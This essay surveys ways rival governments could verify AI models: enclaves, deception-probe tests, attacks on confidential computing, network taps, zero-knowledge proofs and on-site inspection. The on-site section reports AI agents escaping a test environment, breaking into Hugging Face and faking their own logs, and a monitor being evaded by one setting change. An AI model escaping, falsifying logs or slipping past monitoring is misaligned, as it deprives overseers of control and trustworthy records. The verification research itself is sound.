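The third trial did measure a model's internals, but the model's weights were already public. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, ran the vLLM-Lens tool on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights. The test ran inside enclaves on eight Nvidia H200 chips, using a platform from Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential computing. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website, reports the results and puts the overhead from confidential computing at 33–38%.

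The overhead is larger than usual because encryption delays each exchange between the processor and the GPU, and the interpretability tool requires more exchanges. To produce one token, a GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the processor. vLLM normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool inserts Python code between layers to copy the activations, and a replay would skip this code, so the processor has to send every instruction separately.

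Tinfoil's timings make it possible to separate the causes:

| How the model runs | Without confidential computing | With confidential computing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions, no interpretability tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate instructions, no interpretability tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate instructions, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

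Sending the instructions separately made the model take about three and a half times as long to run, before any encryption. Confidential computing then added about a third to that time, and the tool's own code added very little. Overall, the time per run rose from 0.445 seconds in the fastest arrangement to 2.168 seconds in the one an inspector would need, a nearly fivefold increase.

The timings appear to come from a different model, because the post lists GLM-5.1's increases separately, as 6.7% with recorded instructions and 33.4% with the tool. The 38% at the top of the quoted range therefore may not apply to GLM-5.1. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version of the tool could send separate instructions only for the layers it is measuring and replay recordings for the rest.

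Tinfoil has an interest in making the slowdown from confidential computing look small, but others have measured similar slowdowns in ordinary use. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found an overhead below 7% for most typical requests, and Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a speed loss of a low single-digit percentage on Nvidia's newer B200 chips when the system is set up correctly. There is less evidence about models spread over several chips. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026) could find only one public study of this on the generation of chips that Pour Demain used, and it used emulated drivers. Even a fivefold slowdown would be tolerable for an inspection, since a test of a few minutes would then take perhaps half an hour.

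### The glass-box proposal

No trial has yet combined a secret model, a secret test and measurements of activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, describes a system that would combine all three. The paper's term for this is "glass-box" evaluation, because the evaluator can look into the model but cannot take it away.

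The system adds two parts to the enclave. One, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", would give the evaluator's program signals from inside the model without revealing the weights. The program could make much the same requests as with structured access to an ordinary server. The architecture that Pour Demain tested allows similar requests. An evaluator can record activations, steer the model, see which of its specialised sub-networks process each token, and calculate how much each part of the input affects a result.

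The other part controls egress, meaning everything that leaves the enclave. An enclave improves most on ordinary remote access here. The test program can read several terabytes of activations from every layer, calculate the scores, and then delete the activations, so that only the final numbers have to leave.

Even a short list of scores can contain hidden information about the weights. A score stored as a 32-bit number might be 2.2000731, with the last few digits encoding part of the weights. If the egress software rounds every score to two decimal places and allows only values from −10 to 10, just 2,001 values are possible, and each score can carry at most 11 bits. The software could also release the results at a fixed time, so that the length of the run reveals nothing, and record each release in a log that both sides can read.

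The host should not be able to review the result before it goes out, because it could block a result it didn't like. The program that both sides approve has to include the rules for release, and the enclave should send the result to both at the same moment.

The proposal includes three deployment layouts that divide trust between the parties differently, so that a developer who rejects one might accept another. For two governments, the most important choice is probably where to put the machines. The organisers of the 2024 trial note that either party or an outside provider can run an enclave. If the machines are in the host's data centre, the weights never leave the country, but the host controls the building. If they are in the inspector's data centre, the host has to send its rival an encrypted copy of its model, which it would almost certainly refuse to do. Using a neutral third country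 gives neither side control of the building, but the weights still have to leave the host's country. Whoever runs the enclave can also switch it off, so the parties should agree that an interrupted test counts as no result, whatever the reason given.

The proposal describes the underlying confidential computing as ready for use. The instrumentation interface has been designed but not yet built or tested, and the proposal suggests starting with a pilot facility of limited scope.

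### A probe test inside the enclave

Suppose an inspector wants to test a deception probe on a model with 80 layers, using 8,000 saved transcripts, while keeping the probe and the transcripts secret. The test could go as follows.

1. The host commits to its weights and to the code that runs the model. The inspector commits to its probe, threshold and transcripts.
2. The host provides a mock model with the right number of layers and random weights. The inspector uses it to write the test program and check that it runs.
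3. Both sides read the program, compile it and agree on its measurement. The program accepts one probe of 8,192 numbers and has a fixed format for its results.
4. The enclave starts on the host's premises. Each side sends it a fresh random number and checks the signed report.
5. The host sends the encrypted weights, and the inspector sends the encrypted probe, threshold and transcripts. The enclave hashes everything and stops if a hash differs from the commitment.
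6. The program feeds each transcript through the model, takes the activations h at layer 40 just before the reply, calculates w·h + b and compares the score with the threshold.
7. The enclave sends both governments the share of transcripts flagged, the error rates on the controls and the hashes, all signed. It then erases its memory and shuts down.

The enclave hides the probe and the transcripts from the host, and the weights and activations from the inspector. This allows Harack and colleagues' compromise, in which the infrastructure is open but the test content is secret. The same compromise fails on a server that the host controls.

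However, keeping the probe secret lets the inspector cheat. The inspector could set the constant b high enough to push every transcript over the threshold, and the host would see only that its model had failed. Both sides should therefore supply controls. The host could seal 1,000 transcripts of ordinary use that the inspector has not seen, and the inspector could add 1,000 in which the model is known to be lying. A rigged probe would flag the host's ordinary transcripts as well.

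The controls also supply the two error rates used in the earlier prevalence formula. To settle any dispute with the host over its labels for the known lies, the inspector would have to reveal at least some of those transcripts and let the host check them against the commitment.

For a steering test, the two sides must also decide who judges whether the model's replies have changed after the program adds a secret direction to the activations. The enclave can send the replies to the inspector, as it did in AVERI's test, but then much more text leaves the enclave. If another model grades the replies inside the enclave, both sides have to trust that model.

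### What a fixed program cannot explore

A pre-approved program works well for a re-run or a replication, because the inspector knows beforehand what to measure. Independent rediscovery is harder because an inspector who starts with only a suspicion usually has to try something, look at the result and change the method. Each change to the program needs a new round of code review and approval. The host can also see from these reviews where the investigation is heading, and can delay the work if it dislikes the direction.

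The inspector can put some of the trial and error into the program. Suppose the inspector wants to try all 1,200 combinations of the 80 layers, three token positions and five ways of training a probe. If each needed its own approval and took as long as the 2024 trial, the work would take 560 hours. One program could instead train all 1,200 probes inside the enclave and report only the best. The program would have to choose the best probe using one half of the data and measure it on the other, because with so many attempts, one is likely to do well by luck.

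The program can also help the inspector interpret a feature while revealing little about the weights. To find out what the feature responds to, the inspector needs to read the prompts that activate it most. The inspector supplied the prompts, so the enclave only has to return their ID numbers, such as 212, 4,071 and 6,350.

But the inspector has to plan all of this before seeing any data from the model. If the probe scores an AUROC of 0.5, the model may lack the trait, the inspector may have chosen the wrong kind of lie, or the program may contain a mistake. A researcher with full access would look at individual activations and transcripts to find out which. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in a published probe's code only because they could rebuild the probe and compare versions. An inspector who receives a few signed numbers has much less evidence for finding the cause of a result.

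The glass-box interface might make this easier if the two sides approved a list of operations instead of a single program. The inspector could then combine these operations freely until the data leaving the enclave reached an agreed limit. The limit would have to cover the whole investigation, because an inspector with enough individual scores on the same prompt could reconstruct the model's complete activations for it. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests going further by putting a trusted language model inside the box as the go-between.

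An inspector can also practise on an open-weight model first, which would catch most of the programming mistakes. But the practice results are a poor guide to how the probe will behave on the host's model, because probes transferred badly even between kinds of lies on a single model.

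## What if neither government trusts the other's chips?

An enclave protects a test only if the machine's operator and the chipmaker do not collude. The chip hides the data from the operator, and outsiders rely on the chipmaker's certificate to know that the chip is genuine. A chipmaker that wanted to help the operator could certify a fake enclave whose signed report would look valid.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but points out that nobody designed it to resist a great power. He would not rely on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it.

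### Who controls the building and the chips

Suppose the model runs in China on American-designed chips, and the United States inspects it. China owns the building and can open the machines. The American government can pressure the chipmaker, which may know of a flaw in the chip or hold keys that would help it read the weights. The weights would still need a way out of the building, but China could not rule out that the chip provides one. Each government has some power to break the guarantee that the other relies on.

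If an American model runs in the United States on American chips, the host country's side controls both the building and the chipmaker. The host has little to fear from the chip, but China, as the inspector, would be accepting an American company's signature as proof that an American developer had not cheated. The United States would be in the same position if it inspected a Chinese model running on Chinese chips in China.

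Some models also run on chips that lack such attestation. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that enclave attestation depends on particular confidential-computing GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail*, an October 2025 paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that an operator may not need the chipmaker's help. The attack it describes requires physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000.

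The researchers obtained the keys used to certify an Intel processor's attestations, from machines with fully up-to-date status. With those keys they could sign a genuine-looking report for an unprotected program. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI work on unprotected GPUs, and presented another computer's attestation as their own. A related attack worked on recent AMD processors.

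The host risks losing confidentiality. The risk is small if the enclave is in the host's own data centre, because the host already holds the weights. But if the enclave is in the inspector's country or a neutral one, anyone there who can open the machine may be able to read what the enclave protects. The researchers took attestation keys and also extracted secrets directly from running enclaves.

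If the host steals an attestation key, the inspector has no assurance that a result is real. The host could run a milder model, or no model, and sign whatever result it liked. The signature would be valid, so the inspector would have no reason to object. If the inspector learned of the theft a year later, it would have to doubt every result the machine had signed since the host first had access to the machine. It would also have to assume that the host had read its probe and prompts.

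The chipmakers do not think they have to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view and planned no mitigation, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory. This position makes sense for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company and trusts its physical security, but it is little help to an inspector whose main suspect owns the building where the chips are kept.

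Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the relevant part of its existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They report two later countermeasures, which some blockchain services are adopting. One checks that the processor is in a secure cloud facility, and the other accepts only processors on an approved list.

Neither would help if the host owns the secure facility. An approved list of processors could still help an inspector, because it stops the host from signing with a key taken from another machine. But the inspector would need to know that nobody had tampered with the processors before they were listed, and that nobody has been alone with them since.

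### Guards, seals and purpose-built hardware

The most direct remedy is for both governments to guard the machines. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes that both sides continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, the cables to the inspector's equipment, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. They would carry out random inspections of other parts. The guards should come from varied backgrounds and watch each other, since a bribed guard could defeat the arrangement.

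Tamper evidence means the guards have to notice less. A seal with a random pattern that nobody can copy shows whether someone has opened a case. A physically unclonable function does a similar job electronically, using tiny manufacturing differences that give each chip its own response to a test signal. Cankaya treats both as helpful extra layers but doubts that either will be enough on its own against a highly capable state.

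Guarding the machine works well against an attack like TEE.fail, which requires physical access, but it does nothing about a weakness already in the chip when it arrived. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

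Harack suggests a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The host would run its model at home on hardware that produces commitments, and later bring selected data to the neutral site. There the commitments would show whether the data was real, and an agreed program would test it. Checking a probe would also require the weights, so they would have to leave the host's territory, as they would with an enclave in a third country.

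A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small security processor of open design. The processor would monitor the chip's work and enforce rules that both governments had approved. The governments could change the rules later without replacing the chips. The proposal is still in design and early research. Cankaya notes that new AI hardware takes years to arrive, and advises researchers to put little effort into complex chips that two rival states could both trust.

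### Recording the network and re-running samples

Cankaya proposes a system that needs no chip trusted by both governments. Each government brings computers it trusts, and a result counts only if the computers agree. The only parts both sides must trust are simple optical and physical ones, such as a splitter that copies the light in one glass fibre into two. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, and it contains no logic that could hide a sabotaged circuit.

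The system first records the data going into and out of the host's AI chips. The host divides the chips into groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group communicates with the outside only through monitored cables. A network tap on each cable copies the passing data and hashes it in small blocks. The tap runs no software, cannot distinguish prompts from file transfers, and sends the inspector only the hashes. The host keeps the data and lists what each range of hashes represents.

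The host might suspect that the inspector's tap is smuggling out its secrets, so each side checks the equipment it does not trust:

| Part | What it does | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap, which the inspector relies on | Hashes the traffic | The host receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recalculates the hashes |
| Forwarding device, which the host relies on | Receives the hashes and sends them out again, removing any signals hidden in the timing or the light | The inspector's equipment receives a copy of the forwarded data and compares it with the original |
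| Guarded cluster with computers from each side | Re-runs samples | No result leaves unless the computers agree |

The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data. The data goes into a guarded cluster inside the host's data centre, whose only outside connection is the agreed one. The cluster contains at least three separate computer systems: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one from a third party. Each system checks the data against the hashes and reruns the model on the same input.

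Re-running a large model requires powerful chips, and the inspector may not have any that it trusts. The design therefore pairs a small trusted computer with a fast untrusted one. The small computer sends the inputs to the fast one but withholds the result the host has claimed, so the fast one can't copy that result and has to do the calculation. The small computer then only has to compare the two results.

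Cankaya designed the system to check what a data centre is doing, but the cluster can run any approved program, which could include a probe. The tap records text, not activations, but re-running the text reproduces the activations, which the cluster could then score. The inspector would then know how often the probe flags the host's real work, not just answers to test prompts. Swapping the model is also harder, because the re-run has to reproduce replies that the tap has already recorded.

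The host would have to commit to its weights and traffic before seeing the inspector's probe. It would then learn the probe, because its own computer has to run it, so the inspector would need a new one for the next visit.

The host must load its weights onto a computer supplied by the inspector. That computer never leaves the guarded room, but Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, since the other side would notice that no result came out. The parties would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate before investigating.

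The re-run also has to match the original closely, even though different machines round numbers differently. Cankaya would have the host record its chip type, software and exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. A program on different hardware can then add numbers in the original order. He has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-weight model, though his software is not yet optimised for speed. Without an exact match, the three computers could disagree about an answer whose score falls right on the probe's threshold.

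Nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to get experts to correct it. Some parts are close to existing products, since stock exchanges and telephone companies already tap their networks. But the fixed hardware the design calls for to strip hidden signals from network traffic does not exist yet, and nobody knows exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. Monitoring training would require either a much larger guarded area or taps on internal cables that carry far more data.

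The host could also try to get data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. The design aims to cut such channels to below a few kilobits per second, which would make large-scale hidden use difficult but would not stop a short message. It relies on deterrence for the rest. Cheating is worthwhile only if

expected gain > chance of detection × cost of being caught

A host that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time. If each attempt carries a 20% risk of detection, the chance of making 20 attempts without being caught is about 1%.

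But deterrence weakens if the host can blame a mismatch on a malfunction. A failed hash comparison could result from fraud, a software bug or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The draft does not settle how two governments would investigate a mismatch, and an inspector that treated every mismatch as fraud would soon destroy the agreement.

### Proving a probe score

A zero-knowledge proof could let the inspector verify a calculation without trusting any of the host's hardware. The proof is a file that shows that the calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The host produces the proof on its machines, and the inspector checks it on separate machines of its own.

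For a probe w at layer 40, the host would prove that it knows weights W for which all of the following are true:

commit(W) = the commitment the host published earlier
h = the layer-40 activations that W produces from the agreed prompt
w·h + b = the reported score

The inspector knows the commitment, the prompt, the probe and the score. W and h stay secret.

To make the proof, the host's software encodes every intermediate number in the calculation in a set of polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1). If the host changes a number, it gets a different polynomial, and two different polynomials can have the same value at only a few points. Two different straight lines, for instance, cross at most once. The inspector's software checks randomly chosen points from an enormous range, so it will almost certainly hit one where a false calculation gives the wrong value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026)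 reports an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, for such a check in one recent system. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the host's software adds random numbers that hide W and h.

The result does not depend on any chip being trustworthy. A sabotaged processor in the host's hardware could prevent the host from producing a proof, but it could not make a false score pass the check. The inspector has to trust the mathematics and its own copy of the checking software.

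The proof shows that the committed weights give this score on this prompt, but not that the host uses those weights for its real work or that a high score means deception. The host would need the same limit on the number of probes as with ordinary remote access. The commitment also has to be of a kind that the proof can open, so an ordinary SHA-256 hash from an earlier stage may not be enough.

A probe score takes less computation to prove than a reply because the calculation can stop at the layer the probe reads. In an 80-layer model, layers 41 to 80 have no effect on the activations at layer 40, so the host of a layer-40 probe needs to prove only the first 40 layers and the probe's one line of arithmetic. A probe at layer 20 would need about a quarter of the full computation. The host must still include the earlier tokens of the prompt, since each layer mixes information from them into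 the token that the probe reads.

*NanoZK* (2026) already makes a separate proof for each layer, with commitments to the layer's input and output. Each layer's output commitment has to match the next layer's input commitment, which chains the proofs together. For a probe, the host could end the chain at the layer the probe reads. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 47.8 seconds per layer for an older system, zkLLM, with 2,048 tokens of input. At that speed, a full 32-layer model would take 25.5 minutes, and a probe at layer 8 would take a little over six minutes.

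No published system appears to have proved a probe score. The closest is probably *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves how well a model with committed, secret weights meets its training objective on a public set of texts. Replacing the last step of that calculation with the probe score, w·h + b, should not be difficult, since it is far simpler than the steps before it.

### How fast the proofs have become

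Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent studies of AI governance judged zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for frontier models. That judgment was reasonable given the earlier results. According to Cankaya, zkLLM took 803 seconds in 2024 to prove 2,048 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights.

Provable inference has since become much faster. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

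| System | Model tested | Reported proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | Yes |

The comparison slightly favors FlashProve, because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token. FlashProve is still fast enough for a real inspection. If each of the 8,000 transcripts in the enclave example were 1,024 tokens long, one GPU would prove the full computation in about 21 hours, and a probe halfway through the model might need half that time. The proofs would take up about 150 GB, at 18.78 MB each. Checking one takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so a 24-thread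 machine checking 24 proofs at once could finish in about two hours.

The host uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, which would be impractical for a public service but matters little for a single inspection. Preparing the commitment takes another 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests.

Proofs could also replace the guarded cluster in the network-recording design. The inspector would pick records at random as before, and the host would prove each one instead of loading its weights onto the inspector's computer. Cankaya keeps this as a second plan in case the technology matures. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU produces about 108 proofs a day, and at FlashProve's it would produce about 9,300, although those proofs would cover shorter texts.

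FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which is a serious limitation because a transcript in which an AI agent conceals something from its developers could be far longer. Solberg has proved 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds with Sable, but Sable is not zero-knowledge, and he calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve also requires a model that activates only part of its network for each token, and it reveals the model's architecture. Infobae reports that the time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights. The host could deal with that by releasing all the proofs at a fixed time.

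Both governments also need to trust the checking software. Anthropic's team verified FlashProve's security properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean. The fast checker has no such guarantee, although Help Net Security reports that the two checkers agreed on every test proof. An inspector could run the slow checker on a sample of the proofs, or write their own checker.

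### The proved model is not quite the served model

FlashProve and Sable both generate proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the mathematics requires exact arithmetic. Developers normally run their models with rounded decimal numbers, so the two versions sometimes produce different words. Solberg reports that the most likely token differed between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

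Small differences add up over a reply. If 6.8% of tokens differed independently, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in a thousand times. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. These mismatches were a compatibility problem and no sign of fraud, but a government looking for a grievance might treat them as evidence of it.

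A probe's scores could change if the activations differ enough between the two versions. As with a compressed model, the parties would have to recheck the probe and its threshold, in this case by running the same saved transcripts through both versions and comparing the scores on the controls. They would also have to consider whether a trait found in one version is present in the other. The host could avoid all of this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, with some loss of quality.

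Song tries to prove the ordinary decimal calculation instead. The host commits to a record of the whole computation, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are each correct to within an allowed rounding error. So far this has taken 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. One version is meant to hide all secrets, but the proof that it does is unfinished.

Checking only a sample of the computation is also poorly suited to a probe. Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by running cheaper models, and its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. A host could lower a deception score by altering the activations at just one layer, a tiny share of the computation. The proof should therefore cover every step up to the probe.

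*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses sampling to get much greater speed. Its method commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of Llama 2 7B. But each proof contains some of the model's activations and weights, so a host worried about theft would allow few proofs, if any.

### Hiding the probe from the host

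An enclave would have hidden both sides' secrets, but a zero-knowledge proof hides only the host's. The host has to run the inspector's prompt and probe to produce the proof, so it sees both.

The inspector could at least keep the probe secret, using a form of encryption that lets anyone add encrypted numbers together, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. A linear probe requires only these operations. In the toy example, the inspector would encrypt the probe weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant −1. The host would multiply the encrypted weights by its own activations (1.5, 0.2, 0.8), then add the products and the encrypted constant to get an encrypted 2.2, which only the inspector could decrypt. For a real model, this means several thousand multiplications per score, which is much less computation than running the model. The host would still have to prove that it used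 the right activations, and the inspector would have to prove that it reported the decrypted score correctly.

The prompts are harder to hide, because the whole model has to process them. One approach runs the entire model on encrypted data. Another, multi-party computation, splits the data between computers so that none can read it alone. Both are far slower than ordinary computation. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that where a private method is already in use, it can also check that the provider ran the right model, with little extra computation. They have in mind customers of commercial services, whose provider wants to save money. A host state would spend much more to cheat, so the check may not be strong enough for an inspection.

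## What can inspectors learn by working on the host's site?

With proofs and enclaves, both sides fix the test in advance, so the inspector has little room to explore a suspicion. Inspectors can explore more if they work on the host's premises. The inspector works in a room there, on computers that stay on site, and leaves with the results that both sides have agreed to release.

No government is known to have inspected a rival's AI model in this way. But outsiders already examine secret material in banks, nuclear plants, patent lawsuits and company mergers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the rules these outsiders work under, and inspectors of an AI model could adopt most of them.

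### From arrival to exit

The host would first approve the inspectors by name. States already have this right over inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), partly to protect industrial secrets. IAEA inspectors may visit only agreed points in declared facilities, and the host may send someone with them. Inspectors of the AI model would also hand over their phones and other electronics at the door, as visitors do at the American sites that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

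The room could work like the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger. These are isolated physical or digital spaces where the companies log all access and nobody can take material away. Similarly, in patent lawsuits, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer in a lawyer's office and leave without a copy. For a model, the room would need a terminal and a server large enough to run it, with no connection to the outside.

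The two sides would probably argue most about who supplies the computers, because each can be fairly sure only of its own. The host would worry that the inspector's computers could leak data, and the inspector would worry that the host's could give falsified results. Agreeing on software would be easier, because both sides can read and compile an open-source recording tool such as vLLM-Lens. The inspector would bring the probe and prompts on a drive that then stays in the room.

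The host then loads the weights, and the software checks their hash against the earlier commitment. After that, the inspector can work freely. They might run 200 prompts, read the scores at layer 40, notice that short answers score oddly, and try layer 30 with longer answers.

The agreement has to cover what appears on the screen, since inspectors can remember what they read. They need to see score charts and transcript text. The host might block lists of raw activations, though nobody could memorise 8,192 numbers per token or learn much by looking at them. An experienced engineer is more likely to remember ideas, such as how the host structures or trains its model. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor, and argue that an evaluator under strict rules could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move to a rival at once. That is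 reasonable for a private evaluator, but a government inspector returns directly to the rival state.

Merging companies limit this problem with a "clean team", a few people who see the sensitive data and pass on only their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for AI audits, in which part of the audit team sees certain information on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Two governments could let a pair of specialists see the detailed results while their colleagues wait outside. The host should still assume that the specialists' government will question them when they return, and no court could enforce the agreement.

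At the end of the visit, the host would check the inspectors' notes for secrets, and it might withhold unfavorable results by claiming they are secret. The agreement should therefore list the results that inspectors may take with them regardless of the values, such as the share of transcripts flagged and the error rates on the controls.

Both sides would want to wipe the computers used in the inspection. These computers are in the host's building and hold the inspector's probe and prompts. They may also hold saved activations that the host doesn't want anyone to recover. The two sides could jointly remove and shred the drives, and cut the power to clear the working memory. The host would keep the processors.

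But the host could have copied the prompts before the wipe with a hidden camera or an altered keyboard, so the inspector should assume that the host knows every prompt typed in the room. Wiping also destroys evidence that could settle a later dispute. It may be better to keep that evidence on one encrypted drive, lock it in a safe that needs both sides' keys, and destroy the drive after an agreed period.

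### What presence adds

The main benefit of working on site is that inspectors can follow up on unexpected findings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. The investigators asked how OpenAI had put its data together, found limitations in the transcripts they had received, and requested a fuller set. Their work took six days instead of the planned two. A program approved in advance would have analysed only the first set of transcripts.

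Inspectors on site can also examine the systems around the model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from different software, so the monitoring skipped it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered this flaw very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. A rival state's inspector might look for a similar setting that sends certain requests to another model or adds a steering direction in ordinary use, because a test of the committed weights would detect neither.

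The inspector can also talk to staff. Baker and colleagues count interviews among six ways of verifying an AI agreement. They note that interviews are fairly simple and have precedents, but depend on how well any accomplices can lie. To check a probe finding, the inspector could separately interview the people who labelled the data, trained the probe and set the threshold, and ask each of them how many versions the team tried before choosing one. Contradictory answers would be more informative than matching ones, because the host could have coached everyone. Staff who fear their own security services may also say very little, even in a private room.

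Finally, the inspector might see an extra cable leaving a supposedly isolated server, or a technician entering a cabinet during the test. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A server running a harmless substitute has the same lights and fans as one running the real model, and its screen shows whatever the software sends to it. The inspector still needs the hash, the signed hardware report or a re-run on trusted equipment, though being in the room makes some ways of defeating those checks harder.

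Even honest hosts may hold false records. The agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to fake the commands and outputs in their own logs. METR and Redwood Research found such techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing. An inspector who reads a model's logs therefore has to consider whether the host or the model altered them.

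Working on site also avoids sending login details over the internet. Charnock and colleagues consider this important because stealing credentials is among the most common ways to break into an organisation's systems. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an intelligence service would probably make a more determined attempt.

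### How nuclear inspectors hide a measurement

Nuclear arms control has a problem much like the probe problem. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead could measure its radiation, but the full measurement might reveal how the host designs its weapons. An information barrier is a device that takes the full measurement, applies an agreed rule and shows only the answer, usually as a red or green light.

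Take plutonium as an example. It comes in several isotopes, variants with slightly different masses, and each emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector counts the rays at each energy, and a computer uses the counts to estimate how much of each isotope is present. Weapons plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so the rule might be

green light if (plutonium-240 / plutonium-239) < 0.1

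Material with 6% plutonium-240 and 94% plutonium-239 has a ratio of 0.064 and triggers a green light. Material from a power reactor, with perhaps 25% plutonium-240 and 60% plutonium-239, has a ratio of 0.42 and triggers a red light. The inspector learns only whether the ratio is above or below 0.1.

A probe test could work the same way, with activations in place of the gamma-ray counts and the score w·h + b in place of the ratio. The light would show whether the score passed the threshold.

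The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed information barriers under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The barriers were meant to let the IAEA check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning anything secret about it. They tested whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was in the range for weapons, and whether its mass was above an agreed minimum. The three parties built prototypes and drafted a model agreement, but neither country placed any material under the arrangement, so no one ever used the devices to settle a real dispute.

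The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, examined whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such checks. In a 2009 exercise, the two countries rehearsed the dismantling of a mock warhead that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors. The hosts escorted the inspectors and covered anything they were not supposed to see. The inspectors could use seals and radiation measurements to follow the object from one stage to the next, but they could not establish for themselves that it had been a warhead.

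A host might show AI inspectors a substitute model, just as a state might show arms inspectors a fake warhead. One suggestion in arms control is for inspectors to choose a warhead from a missile on active duty, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. AI inspectors on site could similarly choose a server that is answering users' requests and ask for the hash of the weights loaded on it. They should choose the server at the last moment, because the host could otherwise prepare it. They would still need a trusted way to calculate the hash.

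### Who can trust the box?

Britain and Norway also built an information barrier together, and kept it simple so that both could understand it. But the host and the inspector need different assurances about such a device. The host must be sure that it reveals nothing except the light, since a malicious designer could, for example, encode secrets in the delay before the light comes on. The inspector must be sure that the light shows the true result, since a rigged device could turn green whenever the host sends it a hidden signal.

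Checking the device after it is used would help the inspector, but the host can't let the inspector take the device home once it has measured something secret. One remedy is to build several identical devices. The parties draw lots to choose the one they will use, and the inspector takes the others apart.

With n devices, the host's best plan is to rig exactly one. If it rigs two or more, the inspector will take apart at least one of them. So

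chance that the host cheats successfully = 1/n

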